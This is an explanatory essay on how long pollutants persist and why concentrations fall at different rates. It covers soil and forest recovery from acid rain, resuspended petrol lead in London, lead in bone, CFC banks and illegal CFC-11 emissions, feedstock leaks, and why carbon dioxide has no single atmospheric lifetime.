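How quickly trees recover depends on how the pollution harmed them. In the Ore Mountains, on the Czech–German border, more than 40,000 hectares of forest died in the 1970s and 1980s. *Long-Term Monitored Norway Spruce Plots in the Ore Mountains* reports that sulphur dioxide there fell tenfold between 1989 and 1999. At Načetín, a Czech monitoring site, base cations occupied 6% of the soil's exchange sites at a depth of 20 to 40 centimetres in 1994, but only 3% in 2018. Even so, the study that reports this decline concludes in its title that *Forest growth responds more to air pollution than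 soil acidification*.

In *Legacies of acid rain*, Driscoll draws a similar distinction for North America. He lists the harm to red spruce, which acid damages through its needles, as reversible, but the loss of sugar maple as irreversible, because the trees grow poorly without calcium and weathering replaces it slowly. Beech in Austria may have the same problem. *A slight recovery of soils from Acid Rain* reports that three decades of cleaner air had slightly improved the soil at 97 sites in the Vienna Woods, but not the beeches' nutrition.

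### Lead from old petrol in London's air

Lead can also return to the air from the soil. Britain banned leaded petrol in 1999. In *Strong evidence for the continued contribution of lead deposited*, Resongles and colleagues (2021) estimated that 32 to 43% of the lead in London's airborne particles still came from leaded petrol, with an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points.

The team collected 18 samples at street level on Marylebone Road in the summer of 2018 and 20 on a 24-metre-high roof in South Kensington between 2014 and 2018. They measured the lead's isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. Three of lead's four stable isotopes build up as uranium and thorium decay, so the mixture in an ore depends largely on its age. According to Chemistry World, the lead in British petrol came from geologically old deposits, mainly in Australia and Canada, and has a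 low ratio of lead-206 to lead-207. Lead from coal and natural British lead have higher ratios.

If R is this ratio and the air contains only two kinds of lead, the share from petrol is

(R_other − R_sample) ÷ (R_other − R_petrol)

Suppose, with round numbers, that petrol lead has a ratio of 1.08 and lead from all other sources has a ratio of 1.16. Then 38% of the lead in a sample at 1.13 came from petrol. If the ratio for the other sources is 1.15 instead, the share falls to 29%, so the estimate depends a good deal on what researchers assume about those sources. Resongles and colleagues note that the ratios of different industrial and traffic sources increasingly overlap.

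The isotopes clearly do respond to petrol. Smith, Noble and colleagues, in *Evolving Pb isotope signatures of London Airborne Particulate Matter (PM10)*, found that the mixture at a busy London roadside changed sharply between 1998 and 2001, as leaded petrol disappeared. Resongles and colleagues found little change between about 2010 and 2018. The lead in the air also matched the lead in road dust and topsoil, which suggests that wind and traffic keep stirring up old deposits. This is resuspension, and it adds a term to the balance for the air:

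A = (E + rS) × τ

Here r is the fraction of the lead in soil and dust that wind and traffic raise each year. When new emissions E stop, airborne lead falls to rSτ within weeks, and after that it can fall only as fast as the lead in the soil does. A dust particle may stay in the air for just a few hours, but wind and traffic can raise it again and again. The team estimates that between 45 and 800 kilograms of old lead circulates this way in London each year. The range is wide because the amount of dust that vehicles raise is poorly known.

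Braysher, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Lead Isotope Ratio Measurements for Source Identification*, later reached a different conclusion about petrol. They analysed over 200 samples from 23 monitoring stations across Britain and found little evidence of old petrol lead in urban areas. The lead in roadside samples more closely resembled lead from unleaded petrol. The only site that clearly matched leaded petrol was in the countryside near an airfield, where small aircraft still burn it.

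Their instrument typically had an error of about 1%, compared with 0.1% or better for the type that Resongles and colleagues used. In the example above, a 1% error changes the petrol share by 14 percentage points. That is large for a single sample, but the team had about ten from each station, so imprecision alone probably wouldn't hide a share of 40%. The overlap between sources seems a more likely reason for the disagreement, and it makes the London percentage less certain than its margins of error suggest.

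X-ray evidence supports resuspension too, alongside the isotopes. *Urban Airborne Lead* used X-rays to identify the chemical form of lead in 20 air samples from El Paso, Texas. Much of it was attached to decayed plant matter, as lead in soil is, and the study concludes that local soil was the main source. The share of old petrol lead varies between countries, and is smaller where past emissions were lower or present ones are higher. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 40% for Singapore and 4 to 9% for India.

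### How long soil and bone keep lead

Estimates for soil vary widely. Richardson and Friedland cite earlier studies that put the residence time in the forest floor at 17 to 250 years. For Australian topsoil, *A Temporal Association between Accumulated Petrol (Gasoline) Lead Emissions and Motor Neuron Disease* gives an expected half-life of about 700 years.

In New Orleans, soil lead has declined much faster than that. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* reports that the median level in the city's soil fell from 99 to 54 milligrams per kilogram in about 15 years, a half-life of 17 years. City soil gets dug up, built over and washed away, and people have covered it with clean soil in some parts of New Orleans. Lead in residents' blood fell over the same period, which is consistent with soil being a source of exposure, but other sources may have declined at the same time.

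People's bodies also store lead, and *Public and occupational health risks related to lead exposure* reports that 90 to 95% of it is in bone, with a half-life of 20 to 25 years. Someone whose exposure ended in 2000 would still have between two-fifths and a half of that bone lead in 2026. Lead leaves some kinds of bone faster than others. In a group of older American men, lead in the kneecap, which is mostly spongy bone, fell by 23% in three years, while lead in the dense bone of the shin did not change, according to *Low-Level Lead Exposure, Metabolic Syndrome, and Heart Rate Variability*.

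The 35-day half-life that doctors often quote for lead in blood applies only after an exposure of less than about a month, according to *The Epidemiology of Lead Toxicity in Adults*. After years of exposure, the level drops quickly at first and then slowly, because bone keeps releasing lead into the blood. *Cadmium and Lead Exposure, Nephrotoxicity, and Mortality* attributes 45 to 55% of the lead in adults' blood to bone. If all outside exposure stopped, an adult's blood lead would probably fall by about half within months, then decline over decades as bone lost its lead. Bone releases more lead during pregnancy, when the body needs extra calcium. Lead crosses the placenta, so lead that a woman absorbed as a child can reach her own children.

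### How much of the improvement residence time explains

A defender of the argument from residence time could reply that little of the old pollution is still in the air. The concentration of lead in central London's air was 500 to 600 nanograms per cubic metre in the early 1980s, about 300 later that decade, 20 in 2000 and 8 in the summer of 2018, according to Imperial College London's *Lead from leaded petrol persists in London air despite ‘90s ban*. Even if 43% of the lead measured in 2018 came from old petrol, that is less than 1% of the early 1980s concentration. The air lost nearly all its lead because new emissions stopped and the old particles came down within weeks.

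For harm that depends on what people breathe in now, the reply is right. Children born in London after the ban inhale very little lead compared with their parents at the same age, and they would still be inhaling a great deal if lead stayed in the air as long as CFC-11 does. The reply also holds for lung irritation from sulphur dioxide, for haze, and for trees injured by acid on their needles. But lead in London's air took two decades to fall, because Britain took that long to phase it out of petrol and the level in the air fell only as emissions did.

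The remaining lead may still do some harm, since researchers have found no safe level. Resongles expects that the concentration could stay at its current level for the next 50 years without further measures. Lead's short residence time in the air doesn't lower it, because wind and traffic raise more dust as quickly as it settles.

The reply fails for harm that depends on how much pollution has built up. Lead deposition on the American forests fell by 98%, but the average amount in the forest floor did not measurably fall in three decades. When a toddler swallows contaminated soil while playing, the dose depends on how much lead is in the soil, however clean the air is. Similarly, some lakes still lack calcium, although the sulphate that stripped it left the air within weeks of being emitted.

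Some harm doesn't reverse in the people who suffered it. Chen, Gazze and colleagues link childhood lead exposure to lower IQ and note that the damage can be permanent. In the late 1970s, before cleaner air protected children born later, 99.8% of young children in the United States had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. US guidelines now call for action above 3.5.

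## Chlorofluorocarbons in the air and in old foams and refrigerators

Unlike sulphur dioxide and lead, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) stay in the air for decades. The usual estimates are 52 years for CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, and about a century for CFC-12, which cooled most older refrigerators and car air conditioners. The Montreal Protocol required every country to stop making both for such uses by 2010, but much of what factories had already made is still leaking out of walls, roofs and discarded equipment. So the first premise of the argument from residence time, that the source stops, is false for these gases, and their concentrations fall more slowly than they would if emissions had stopped.

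### Why CFCs last for decades

The sinks that remove sulphur dioxide have little effect on CFCs. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out. Hydroxyl destroys many gases by pulling off a hydrogen atom, but CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers liked CFCs because they react with almost nothing, which made them safe to use in kitchens.

Strong ultraviolet light can break a CFC molecule's carbon-chlorine bonds, but the ozone layer absorbs nearly all of that light before it reaches the ground, so the molecule has to rise above much of the ozone layer before anything destroys it. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) gives about 3 to 7 years for air to travel from the ground to that region and back. Many molecules come down intact and may spend years near the ground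 before they rise again. CFC-12 absorbs ultraviolet light less readily than CFC-11 and has to rise higher on average, so it lasts longer.

A CFC molecule damages ozone at the end of its time in the air, when light breaks it apart and frees its chlorine. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and weather agency, explains that over Antarctica this chlorine, together with bromine from other gases, interacts with cloud particles and destroys ozone.

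The table compares estimates by Lickley and colleagues with those that SPARC, an international research project on the stratosphere, recommended in 2013. Brackets give 95% ranges.

| Gas | SPARC | Lickley and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 52 years (43–67) | 49 years (44–55) |
| CFC-12 | 102 years (88–122) | 85 years (77–96) |
| CFC-113, mainly a solvent | 93 years (82–109) | 80 years (74–89) |

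Lickley and colleagues estimated all three lifetimes together. The same winds and light govern all three gases, so a climate model that gives a short lifetime for one tends to give short lifetimes for the others. Their result depends strongly on this link. When they treated each gas separately, only CFC-12's lifetime came out clearly shorter than in the models.

The lifetimes have also changed over time. While emissions were growing quickly, concentrations in the stratosphere lagged several years behind those in the air below, so a smaller share of each gas was high enough for light to destroy it. The yearly loss was therefore small compared with the burden, which made the lifetime longer, and the lifetime fell towards its steady value as growth slowed.

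### Emissions replace much of what sunlight destroys

In 2016 the concentration of CFC-11 near the ground was roughly 230 parts per trillion, or about 5.2 million tonnes in the whole atmosphere. Dividing that amount by the gas's atmospheric lifetime of 52 years gives a loss of 100,000 tonnes, or 1.9%, a year. Without new emissions, the amount would halve in 36 years.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, report that the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell by 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. At the first rate the amount would take about 80 years to halve, and at the second about 170.

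Emissions explain the difference. Montzka and colleagues estimated that 67,000 tonnes of CFC-11 were emitted each year from 2014 to 2016. They assumed a lifetime of 57.5 years, which implies a yearly loss of 90,000 tonnes. Subtracting emissions leaves a net loss of 23,000 tonnes, which matches the measured decline. With a lifetime of 52 years, emissions would have to be about 77,000 tonnes a year to fit the same measurements. In either case, emissions replaced at least two-thirds of the CFC-11 that sunlight destroyed each year.

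Lifetime is a better guide to how quickly a gas declines when people did not store it. Methyl chloroform, a solvent, has a lifetime of about 5 years, and most solvents evaporate soon after use, so its concentration in the air fell quickly once production for such uses ended. According to Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts*, this decline and smaller ones in methyl bromide and the halons used in fire extinguishers account for most of the improvement in the stratosphere since about 2000. The fastest part of the recovery is therefore over, and the rest depends increasingly on CFCs.

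### The air and the bank as two reservoirs

In the 1970s, most CFCs went into spray cans, solvents and foams that released them almost at once. As countries phased out those uses, a growing share went into refrigeration, air conditioning and insulation, which are designed to hold the gas in. Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that up to 90% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 made in the 1990s went into these banks.

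The simplest description treats the bank as a second reservoir that leaks into the air. If B is the amount in the bank, k the fraction that leaks each year, A the amount in the air and τ the lifetime there, then after production stops

dB/dt = −kB

dA/dt = kB − A/τ

The bank shrinks exponentially. The amount in the air is what remains of the original burden, plus what has leaked since and not yet broken down:

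A(t) = A₀e^(−t/τ) + [kB₀ ÷ (k − 1/τ)] × (e^(−t/τ) − e^(−kt))

The 2020 projections of Lickley and colleagues correspond to a CFC-11 bank of roughly 1.45 million tonnes in 2020 that leaks about 3% a year. The air then held about 5 million tonnes. With those starting values and a lifetime of 52 years, the amounts in millions of tonnes are:

| Years after the start | Left in the bank | In the air, with no bank | In the air, with the leaking bank |
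|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

At the start, the air loses 96,000 tonnes a year and gains 43,500 from the bank in old foams and refrigerators, so the amount in the air falls by about 1% a year instead of the 1.9% it would fall without the bank. It takes 51 years to halve instead of 36. It reaches 1.9 million tonnes 18 years later than it would without the bank, although the bank is less than a third as large as the amount already in the air.

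In the long run, the amount in the air declines at the rate of the slower reservoir. A bank that leaks 3% a year has an e-folding time of 33 years, which is shorter than the atmospheric lifetime of 52 years, so the decline eventually approaches the rate set by the atmospheric lifetime. If the bank leaked only 1% a year, its e-folding time would be 100 years. Each year's emissions would be smaller, but the last part of the decline would match the bank's rate and take about twice as long as the atmospheric lifetime suggests.

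### How much CFC-11 is still in the bank

Nobody can measure the bank directly, but one way to estimate it is to subtract everything that has escaped from everything factories have ever made. Researchers infer the escaped amount from concentrations in the air and an assumed lifetime. The estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either changes it a lot. Lickley and colleagues show in the 2020 study that with a constant lifetime of 45 years, CFC-11's bank would have been empty by 2010. With longer lifetimes from climate models, averaging 63 years, it would have held nearly a million tonnes. Raising the production figures by 5% makes the estimated bank about 50% larger.

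The other way to estimate the banks is to build an inventory from sales records and assume a leak rate for each kind of product. The two methods disagreed in the early 2000s, when inventories gave much larger estimates of the banks than the United Nations ozone assessment did.

Lickley and colleagues combined an inventory with emissions inferred from measurements of the air. They gave a range of plausible values for past production, for the share that escapes during manufacture and for the share that leaks each year from the bank, the CFCs still held in products such as foams and refrigerators. Using a Bayesian method, they simulated many possible histories with these values and gave more weight to those whose emissions agreed with the ones inferred from the air. They estimated larger banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 than the latest UN assessment at the time, partly because total CFC-11 production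 since 1955 had probably been about 13% higher than earlier assessments assumed.

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress*, used a more detailed inventory. They tracked CFC-11 through manufacture, use, demolition and landfill in each region, and let the lifespans of buildings and appliances vary. They estimate that the bank peaked at about 2 million tonnes around 1995 and fell to 1.04 million by 2015 and 680,000 by 2025, with a range of 350,000 to 950,000 for the 2025 figure. They project that it would fall to 120,000 tonnes by 2050.

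That is much less than the 1.45 million tonnes that the 2020 projections imply for five years earlier. The studies differ less over future emissions. Lickley and colleagues project that existing banks will emit about 1.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 between 2020 and 2100. Liu and colleagues project 890,000 tonnes from 2025 to 2100 if nobody has made more since the ban, with a range of 550,000 to 1.35 million. Their projected emissions exceed their estimate of the bank, presumably because foam already in landfills also keeps leaking.

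A single leak rate hides the way foam behaves. Liu and colleagues assume that insulating boards lose about 1% of their gas a year while the building stands, and much more when someone demolishes it. They give the share of boards still in place after t years as

f(t) = e^(−((t + 0.5)/u)^β)

with typical values of 50 for u and 6 for β. This leaves 95% of the boards in place after 30 years, 75% after 40 years, 35% after 50 and only 4% after 60. Builders who put up a roof in 1975 did not decide when its gas would escape, and most of it may come out between 2015 and 2035. Emissions from a shrinking bank can therefore rise for a while, which the equation dB/dt = −kB doesn't allow.

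### What destroying the banks would achieve

The Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption of CFCs but doesn't forbid emissions from existing banks. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (2020) calls this a major gap in the treaty's strategy.

To estimate how much the banks delay the ozone layer's recovery, Lickley and colleagues compared a future in which the banks leak undisturbed with two in which they are all destroyed at once. They measured recovery by the total chlorine and bromine in the polar stratosphere, with bromine weighted by how much ozone it destroys. They counted recovery as a return to the level of 1980, before the ozone hole became severe. If the banks leak, this happens in 2080. Destroying them all in 2020 would have brought the date forward to 2074, and destroying them in 2000 would have brought it forward to 2067.

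Six years is much less than the 18-year delay in the two-reservoir example, which counts only CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues attribute a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere to CFC-11. The rest comes from other gases, and emptying foams does little to speed up their decline.

CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. Destroying all the CFCs in old foams and equipment in 2020 would have prevented emissions equivalent to about 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on the usual comparison of warming over 100 years. Lickley and colleagues note that the European Union's pledged cuts for 2019 to 2030 total about 7 billion tonnes.

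Nobody could collect every old refrigerator and wall panel in the world, so these dates are upper limits. Liu and colleagues tested a more practical scenario in which every country collects foam from products at the end of their life and destroys 85% of the CFC-11 in it. Starting in 2025 would have cut emissions between 2025 and 2100 by 50 to 52%, while starting in 2030 cuts them by 42%. Since they expect about 980,000 tonnes of emissions if some illegal production took place, the five-year delay lets roughly 80,000 to 100,000 more tonnes escape, with the same climate effect as 0.4 to 0.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

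The delay greatly reduces how much gas can be recovered, because demolition is at its peak. A programme that begins in 2030 can't recover gas from a roof that a crew broke up in 2027. Even the early start saves only about half, because foam leaks while it is in use and landfills already hold a lot of foam. Liu and colleagues expect landfills to become the main source of emissions by about 2050.

Removing foam before the end of a building's life is not clearly a good idea either, because insulation saves energy. Lickley and colleagues recommend weighing the energy saved against the gas in the foam. They also mention a cheaper option for waste foam, burying it carefully without shredding it, so that the soil breaks down some of the gas as it seeps out.

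Destroying recovered gas is easier. In November 2026, at a meeting in Kigali, the countries in the Montreal Protocol approved steam plasma arc as another method. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the approval is for concentrated sources. Foam holds its gas in millions of tiny bubbles, so a recycler would have to extract it first.

### New production or leaking banks

In both studies, banks account for a large part of present emissions. The studies differ on why CFC-11 emissions rose in the 2010s, when countries reported making almost no CFC-11.

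Montzka and colleagues noticed the rise in emissions because the decline in CFC-11 slowed by half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had increased by 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000, or about 25%. A change in the winds could also have slowed the decline by carrying less CFC-11 up to where it breaks down. They simulated this in two climate models and concluded that the winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

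Other measurements suggested that the emissions were real. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere and takes time to spread south, so the difference in concentration between the hemispheres follows emissions fairly closely. This difference grew by 50%, which none of the simulations with constant emissions reproduced.

Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii gave a clue to where the emissions came from. Every autumn since 2009, air arriving there from eastern Asia had carried matching peaks of two other industrial chemicals. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. This is hard to explain by changes in the stratosphere and suggests that someone in the region started emitting much more CFC-11.

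Montzka and colleagues thought leaks from the bank of CFC-11 in old foams and refrigerators were an unlikely cause of the rise in emissions. If the reported production figures were right, the share of the bank that escaped each year would have had to double within 15 years. They also expected the demolition of old buildings to raise emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but emissions in the United States had fallen between 2008 and 2014. They concluded that someone was making CFC-11 in breach of the treaty.

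In their 2021 study, Lickley and colleagues estimated how much of the gas could not have come from banks:

| CFC-11, tonnes a year | 2002–2012 | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | 66,600 | 77,600 |
| From banks | 66,200 | 54,400 |
| From other sources (95% range) | about 0 | 23,200 (13,700–35,800) |

The unexplained emissions are about twice the rise in total emissions, because emissions from banks should have been falling at the same time. In 2019, Rigby and colleagues traced an increase of 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, to eastern China. Lickley and colleagues consider it unlikely, though possible, that eastern China was the only source.

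Liu and colleagues object that researchers know too little about demolition to rule banks out. In their model, products containing up to 65,000 tonnes of CFC-11 reached the end of their lives each year between 2014 and 2018, and products still in use leaked another 13,000 tonnes a year. Published estimates of the share that escapes at the end of a product's life range from 20% to 100%. Simply adding the leaks to the gas that escapes at that point gives bank emissions of 26,000 to 78,000 tonnes a year. Total emissions in those years, estimated from measurements of the air, were 69,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 10,000. Banks could account for all of them if nearly nine-tenths of the gas escaped at demolition.

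They can also partly explain why the rise appeared in China. Most of the CFC-11 there went into refrigerators, which people throw away sooner than they demolish buildings, and waste handling releases more of the gas. The amount in discarded products in China doubled from 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 10,000 in 2014. Liu and colleagues estimate that emissions from China's CFC-11 banks rose by about 3,000 tonnes a year. Atmospheric measurements showed an increase of 7,000 ± 4,000 tonnes a year for eastern China.

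Chinese inspectors found little illegal production of CFC-11 in 2018. They seized 29.9 tonnes and found that 10 of 1,172 companies making a foam ingredient had used some of the gas. But inspections are weak evidence of how much a hidden industry made in earlier years, especially when they follow a widely reported study of the problem.

The central estimate in Liu and colleagues' inventory supports the conclusion that there was new production almost as strongly as the work they criticise. It puts emissions without any illegal production at 43,000 tonnes a year, which leaves 26,000 of the measured 69,000 unexplained, close to the 23,000 that Lickley and colleagues found. The top of the inventory's range, 56,000, is still below the central measurement, though close to the lower end of the measurement's margin of error. Liu and colleagues write that banks "partially explain" the surge, and they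 assume some illegal production in their intermediate scenario.

The weak point on the other side is Lickley and colleagues' assumption that banks leaked a constant share of their gas after 2010. If demolition raised that share, their method would have counted the extra gas as new production. They also found 18,300 tonnes a year of unexplained CFC-12, with an uncertainty range that just includes zero. This may point to illegal factories, since most plants that make CFC-11 also make CFC-12, but it could equally mean that the assumed leak rates are too low for both gases.

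New production probably caused most of the rise, because it explains the sudden change in the air at Mauna Loa better than the gradual ageing of buildings and appliances does. The amount the factories made is far less certain. A better network of monitoring stations would help, but at their 2026 meeting the parties to the Montreal Protocol could not agree on arrangements for one.

The answer affects future emissions too, because most illegal CFC-11 probably went into new foam. In their 2020 study, Lickley and colleagues assumed that only about 20% of it escaped at once, and estimated that the bank had grown by 140,000 tonnes as a result. The worst case that Liu and colleagues considered adds about 950,000 tonnes, which takes the bank almost back to its 1995 peak. They think this is implausible because the inspectors found so little. Their intermediate scenario adds about 100,000 tonnes. Almost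 all of that would have left the bank by 2050 if it went into refrigerators, but about 40,000 tonnes would remain if builders sprayed it into walls.

### Leaks from chemical plants

Some emissions come from ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol lets companies make without limit as feedstock, raw material that a factory turns into another chemical. Negotiators expected feedstock use to shrink and thought that only about 0.5% of the production would leak.

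In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report that both expectations were wrong. Feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and typical losses are 3.6% of production. About 2.5% escapes while factories make the feedstock, 0.5% during distribution and 0.6% during conversion into the final product. For carbon tetrachloride, an important raw material for newer refrigerants, they use a loss rate of 4.3%.

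The growth figure is in tonnes, so it overstates the growth in harm. One of the feedstocks that has grown most is HCFC-22, which destroys about 5% as much ozone per tonne as CFC-11. But carbon tetrachloride, which destroys slightly more ozone per tonne than CFC-11, has also grown, by 4 to 5% a year since 2014.

Atmospheric measurements provide some of the evidence for higher losses. After 2010, carbon tetrachloride emissions stayed at tens of thousands of tonnes a year, far more than a 0.5% leak and the known old sources could explain. CFC-113 shows a similar gap. Lickley and colleagues (2020) estimated its emissions at about 7,300 tonnes a year between 2005 and 2015. Factories used some 131,000 tonnes as feedstock in 2014, and a 0.5% leak would release only about 700 tonnes. Companies had used CFC-113 mainly as a solvent, so old banks cannot account for the difference.

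Banks and feedstock leaks call for different calculations. A bank eventually empties even if nobody acts. But if a factory leaks 7,300 tonnes of CFC-113 every year, the amount in the air would never fall below a certain level. The gas's 93-year lifetime only determines how high that level is. The one-reservoir formula gives it as 7,300 × 93, or about 680,000 tonnes.

Reimann and colleagues projected how the leaks would affect chlorine in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes. If leaks stay at the present share of production, chlorine returns to its 1980 level in 2073, with a range of 2072 to 2077. If factories had cut losses to 0.5% from 2024, the date would be 2066. Stopping the leaks altogether would bring the date forward by only one more year, so nearly all the benefit comes from reaching the 0.5% level that the negotiators had assumed.

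The seven-year estimate depends on guesses about industry decades ahead. Reimann and colleagues assume that the use of carbon tetrachloride stops growing after 2034 and that no feedstock's use grows after 2050. If the use of every feedstock kept growing at the past decade's rate until 2050, the delay would be well over ten years. Halon-1301, which factories use to make an insecticide and some drugs, could add another four years if its losses are as high as one estimate suggests.

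### The large ozone hole of 2026

Ozone can recover before chlorine does, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 ozone assessment projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full text of the next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

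Progress this slow is hard to see from one year to the next because the size of the ozone hole varies far more. The level of ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to its level before the ozone hole, or a little over one percentage point a year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season.

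The chemistry had hardly changed in between. In 2026 the polar vortex, the ring of wind that circles Antarctica each winter and spring, was unusually large and strong. It enclosed a wider area of air cold enough for the clouds that help chlorine destroy ozone to form. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000, the same weather would have produced an ozone hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

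## Why carbon dioxide has no single lifetime

The second premise of the argument from residence time is that the amount in the air decays at a fixed rate once the source stops. This is roughly true of CFC-11, because ultraviolet light is its only important sink. It is not true of carbon dioxide, which nothing in the lower air breaks up. The gas moves into plants, soil and seawater, much of it comes back, and the process that finally turns it into rock takes hundreds of thousands of years.

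An individual molecule of carbon dioxide spends only about four years in the air on average. But when people add carbon dioxide, they raise the total amount in the air, and part of that increase will still be there in 10,000 years.

### Other molecules replace those that leave

In 2009 Robert Essenhigh, a mechanical engineer at Ohio State University, used the short figure to argue that burning fossil fuels does not cause global warming. Peter (2009), in *The Political Mess That Is Man-Caused Global Warming*, a blog post that welcomed the paper, reprinted its abstract, which attributes the rise in carbon dioxide to natural warming. Skeptical Science's *Residence Time and Prof Essenhigh* lists the flows that Essenhigh used:

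| Billion tonnes of carbon a year | Into the air | Out of the air |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 60 | 61.3 |
| Surface ocean | 90 | 92 |
| Fossil fuels | 5.5 | none |
| Total | 155.5 | 153.3 |

The air held 750 billion tonnes of carbon, so the residence time is 750 ÷ 153.3, or 4.9 years.

That is correct for a molecule. But plants and the sea return 150 billion of the 153.3 billion tonnes that leave the air each year. This exchange changes which molecules are in the air but not how many. Net removal is only the remaining 3.3 billion tonnes.

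Gavin Cawley, a British computer scientist, published a reply to Essenhigh in 2011 and summarised it in Skeptical Science's *The Independence of Global Warming on Residence Time of CO2*. It relies on the conservation of mass. If C′ is the yearly increase in the air, E_a what people emit, E_n what nature emits and U_n what nature takes up, then

C′ = E_a + E_n − U_n

and therefore

E_n − U_n = C′ − E_a

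Both terms on the right are well measured. With Essenhigh's own figures, the result is 2.2 − 5.5 = −3.3, so nature takes up more carbon than it emits. A warming ocean cannot be causing the increase if the natural world as a whole is absorbing carbon. Cawley found a negative result in each of at least 50 years. The argument doesn't use the residence time or require estimates of the separate natural flows.

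Essenhigh also relied on radioactive carbon. Nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s left a large excess of carbon-14 in the air, which then fell with an e-folding time of 16 years. Köhler, Hauck and colleagues explain in *Comment on "Scrutinizing the carbon cycle and CO2 residence time in the atmosphere"* that this decline does not measure how quickly excess carbon dioxide leaves the air. When a carbon-14 atom goes into the sea and an ordinary carbon atom comes out, the air becomes less radioactive but contains as much carbon dioxide as before. Burning fossil fuels speeds up the apparent decline, because their carbon is too old to contain any carbon-14 and dilutes what is left.

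Köhler and colleagues were answering a 2017 paper by Hermann Harde, who had calculated that molecules from human emissions make up only 15% of the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide since industrialisation. Even if that were right, it would not show that nature caused the other 85%. Exchange with the sea and forests has replaced many of the fossil molecules in the air with natural ones, but the total is higher only because people added carbon. Between 1750 and 2010, people emitted 518 billion tonnes of carbon, including carbon from cleared land. The air gained 238 billion tonnes, the ocean about 150 billion and the land the remaining 130 billion.

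Dividing the excess carbon in the air by the net removal gives a better estimate of how long the added carbon lasts, but it wrongly assumes that the sinks remove the same fraction of the excess each year. The fraction falls as the fast sinks fill up, so Archer, Eby and colleagues (2009) also reject this estimate in *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide*. In their round numbers, the excess was about 200 billion tonnes, and the ocean and the land were each taking up about 2 billion tonnes a year, which gives 50 years, or 100 years if only the ocean counts.

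### The sinks, from fastest to slowest

When carbon dioxide in the air increases, plants respond almost at once. They lose less water through their pores, grow more and store carbon in wood and soil. Warming works against this by speeding up the decay of dead matter in the soil. The land takes up most of its share within a few decades and may later release some of it. *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions* (Joos, Roth and colleagues, 2013) compares simulations in which the land held 19% of an added amount after 20 years, 23% after 100 and 16% after 1,000. The uncertainty is nearly as large as the figures, and in a few runs the land lost carbon overall.

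The surface of the ocean also responds quickly, but its chemistry limits how much it can hold. Dissolved carbon dioxide reacts with carbonate, a negatively charged ion in seawater, to form bicarbonate:

CO₂ + CO₃²⁻ + H₂O → 2 HCO₃⁻

About 90% of the dissolved inorganic carbon in the sea is bicarbonate and 9% is carbonate. Only 1% is carbon dioxide, and that is the only form that can pass between water and air. Oceanographers describe the resulting bottleneck with the Revelle factor R:

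R = (percentage change in dissolved carbon dioxide) ÷ (percentage change in all dissolved inorganic carbon)

The Revelle factor ranges from 8 to 15 in the open ocean. Where it is 8, doubling the carbon dioxide in the water raises the total dissolved carbon by only about 12.5%. As the water absorbs more carbon dioxide, its carbonate declines and the Revelle factor rises, so each further tonne is harder to absorb.

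Most of the ocean's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide is in the deep water, which has to mix with the surface before it can take up any. According to RealClimate, a site run by climate scientists, the tropical surface comes into balance with the air in about a year and the deep sea in about a thousand years. Archer and colleagues compared models of a sudden release of 1,000 or 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, the larger amount being about what all the world's coal, oil and gas contain. Ocean uptake had an e-folding time of roughly 250 years for the smaller release and 450 years for the larger one.

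This process ends before the added carbon dioxide is gone. With ocean uptake alone, about 20% of the smaller release and about 35% of the larger one were still in the air when the concentration levelled off. If the air and the sea were sealed in a container together, that share would stay in the air forever. The one-reservoir formula fails for carbon dioxide mainly because it assumes the burden falls towards its original level, while the fast sinks only bring it down to a higher one.

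Calcium carbonate, the material of seashells, brings the level down further. Carbon dioxide has made the water more acidic, so the water dissolves old shells on the sea floor:

CO₂ + CaCO₃ + H₂O → 2 HCO₃⁻

The dissolving shells neutralise the acid, so the sea can absorb more carbon dioxide from the air. This takes 3,000 to 7,000 years, partly because they leave a layer of clay that protects the shells underneath. Rivers also bring in dissolved limestone from the land.

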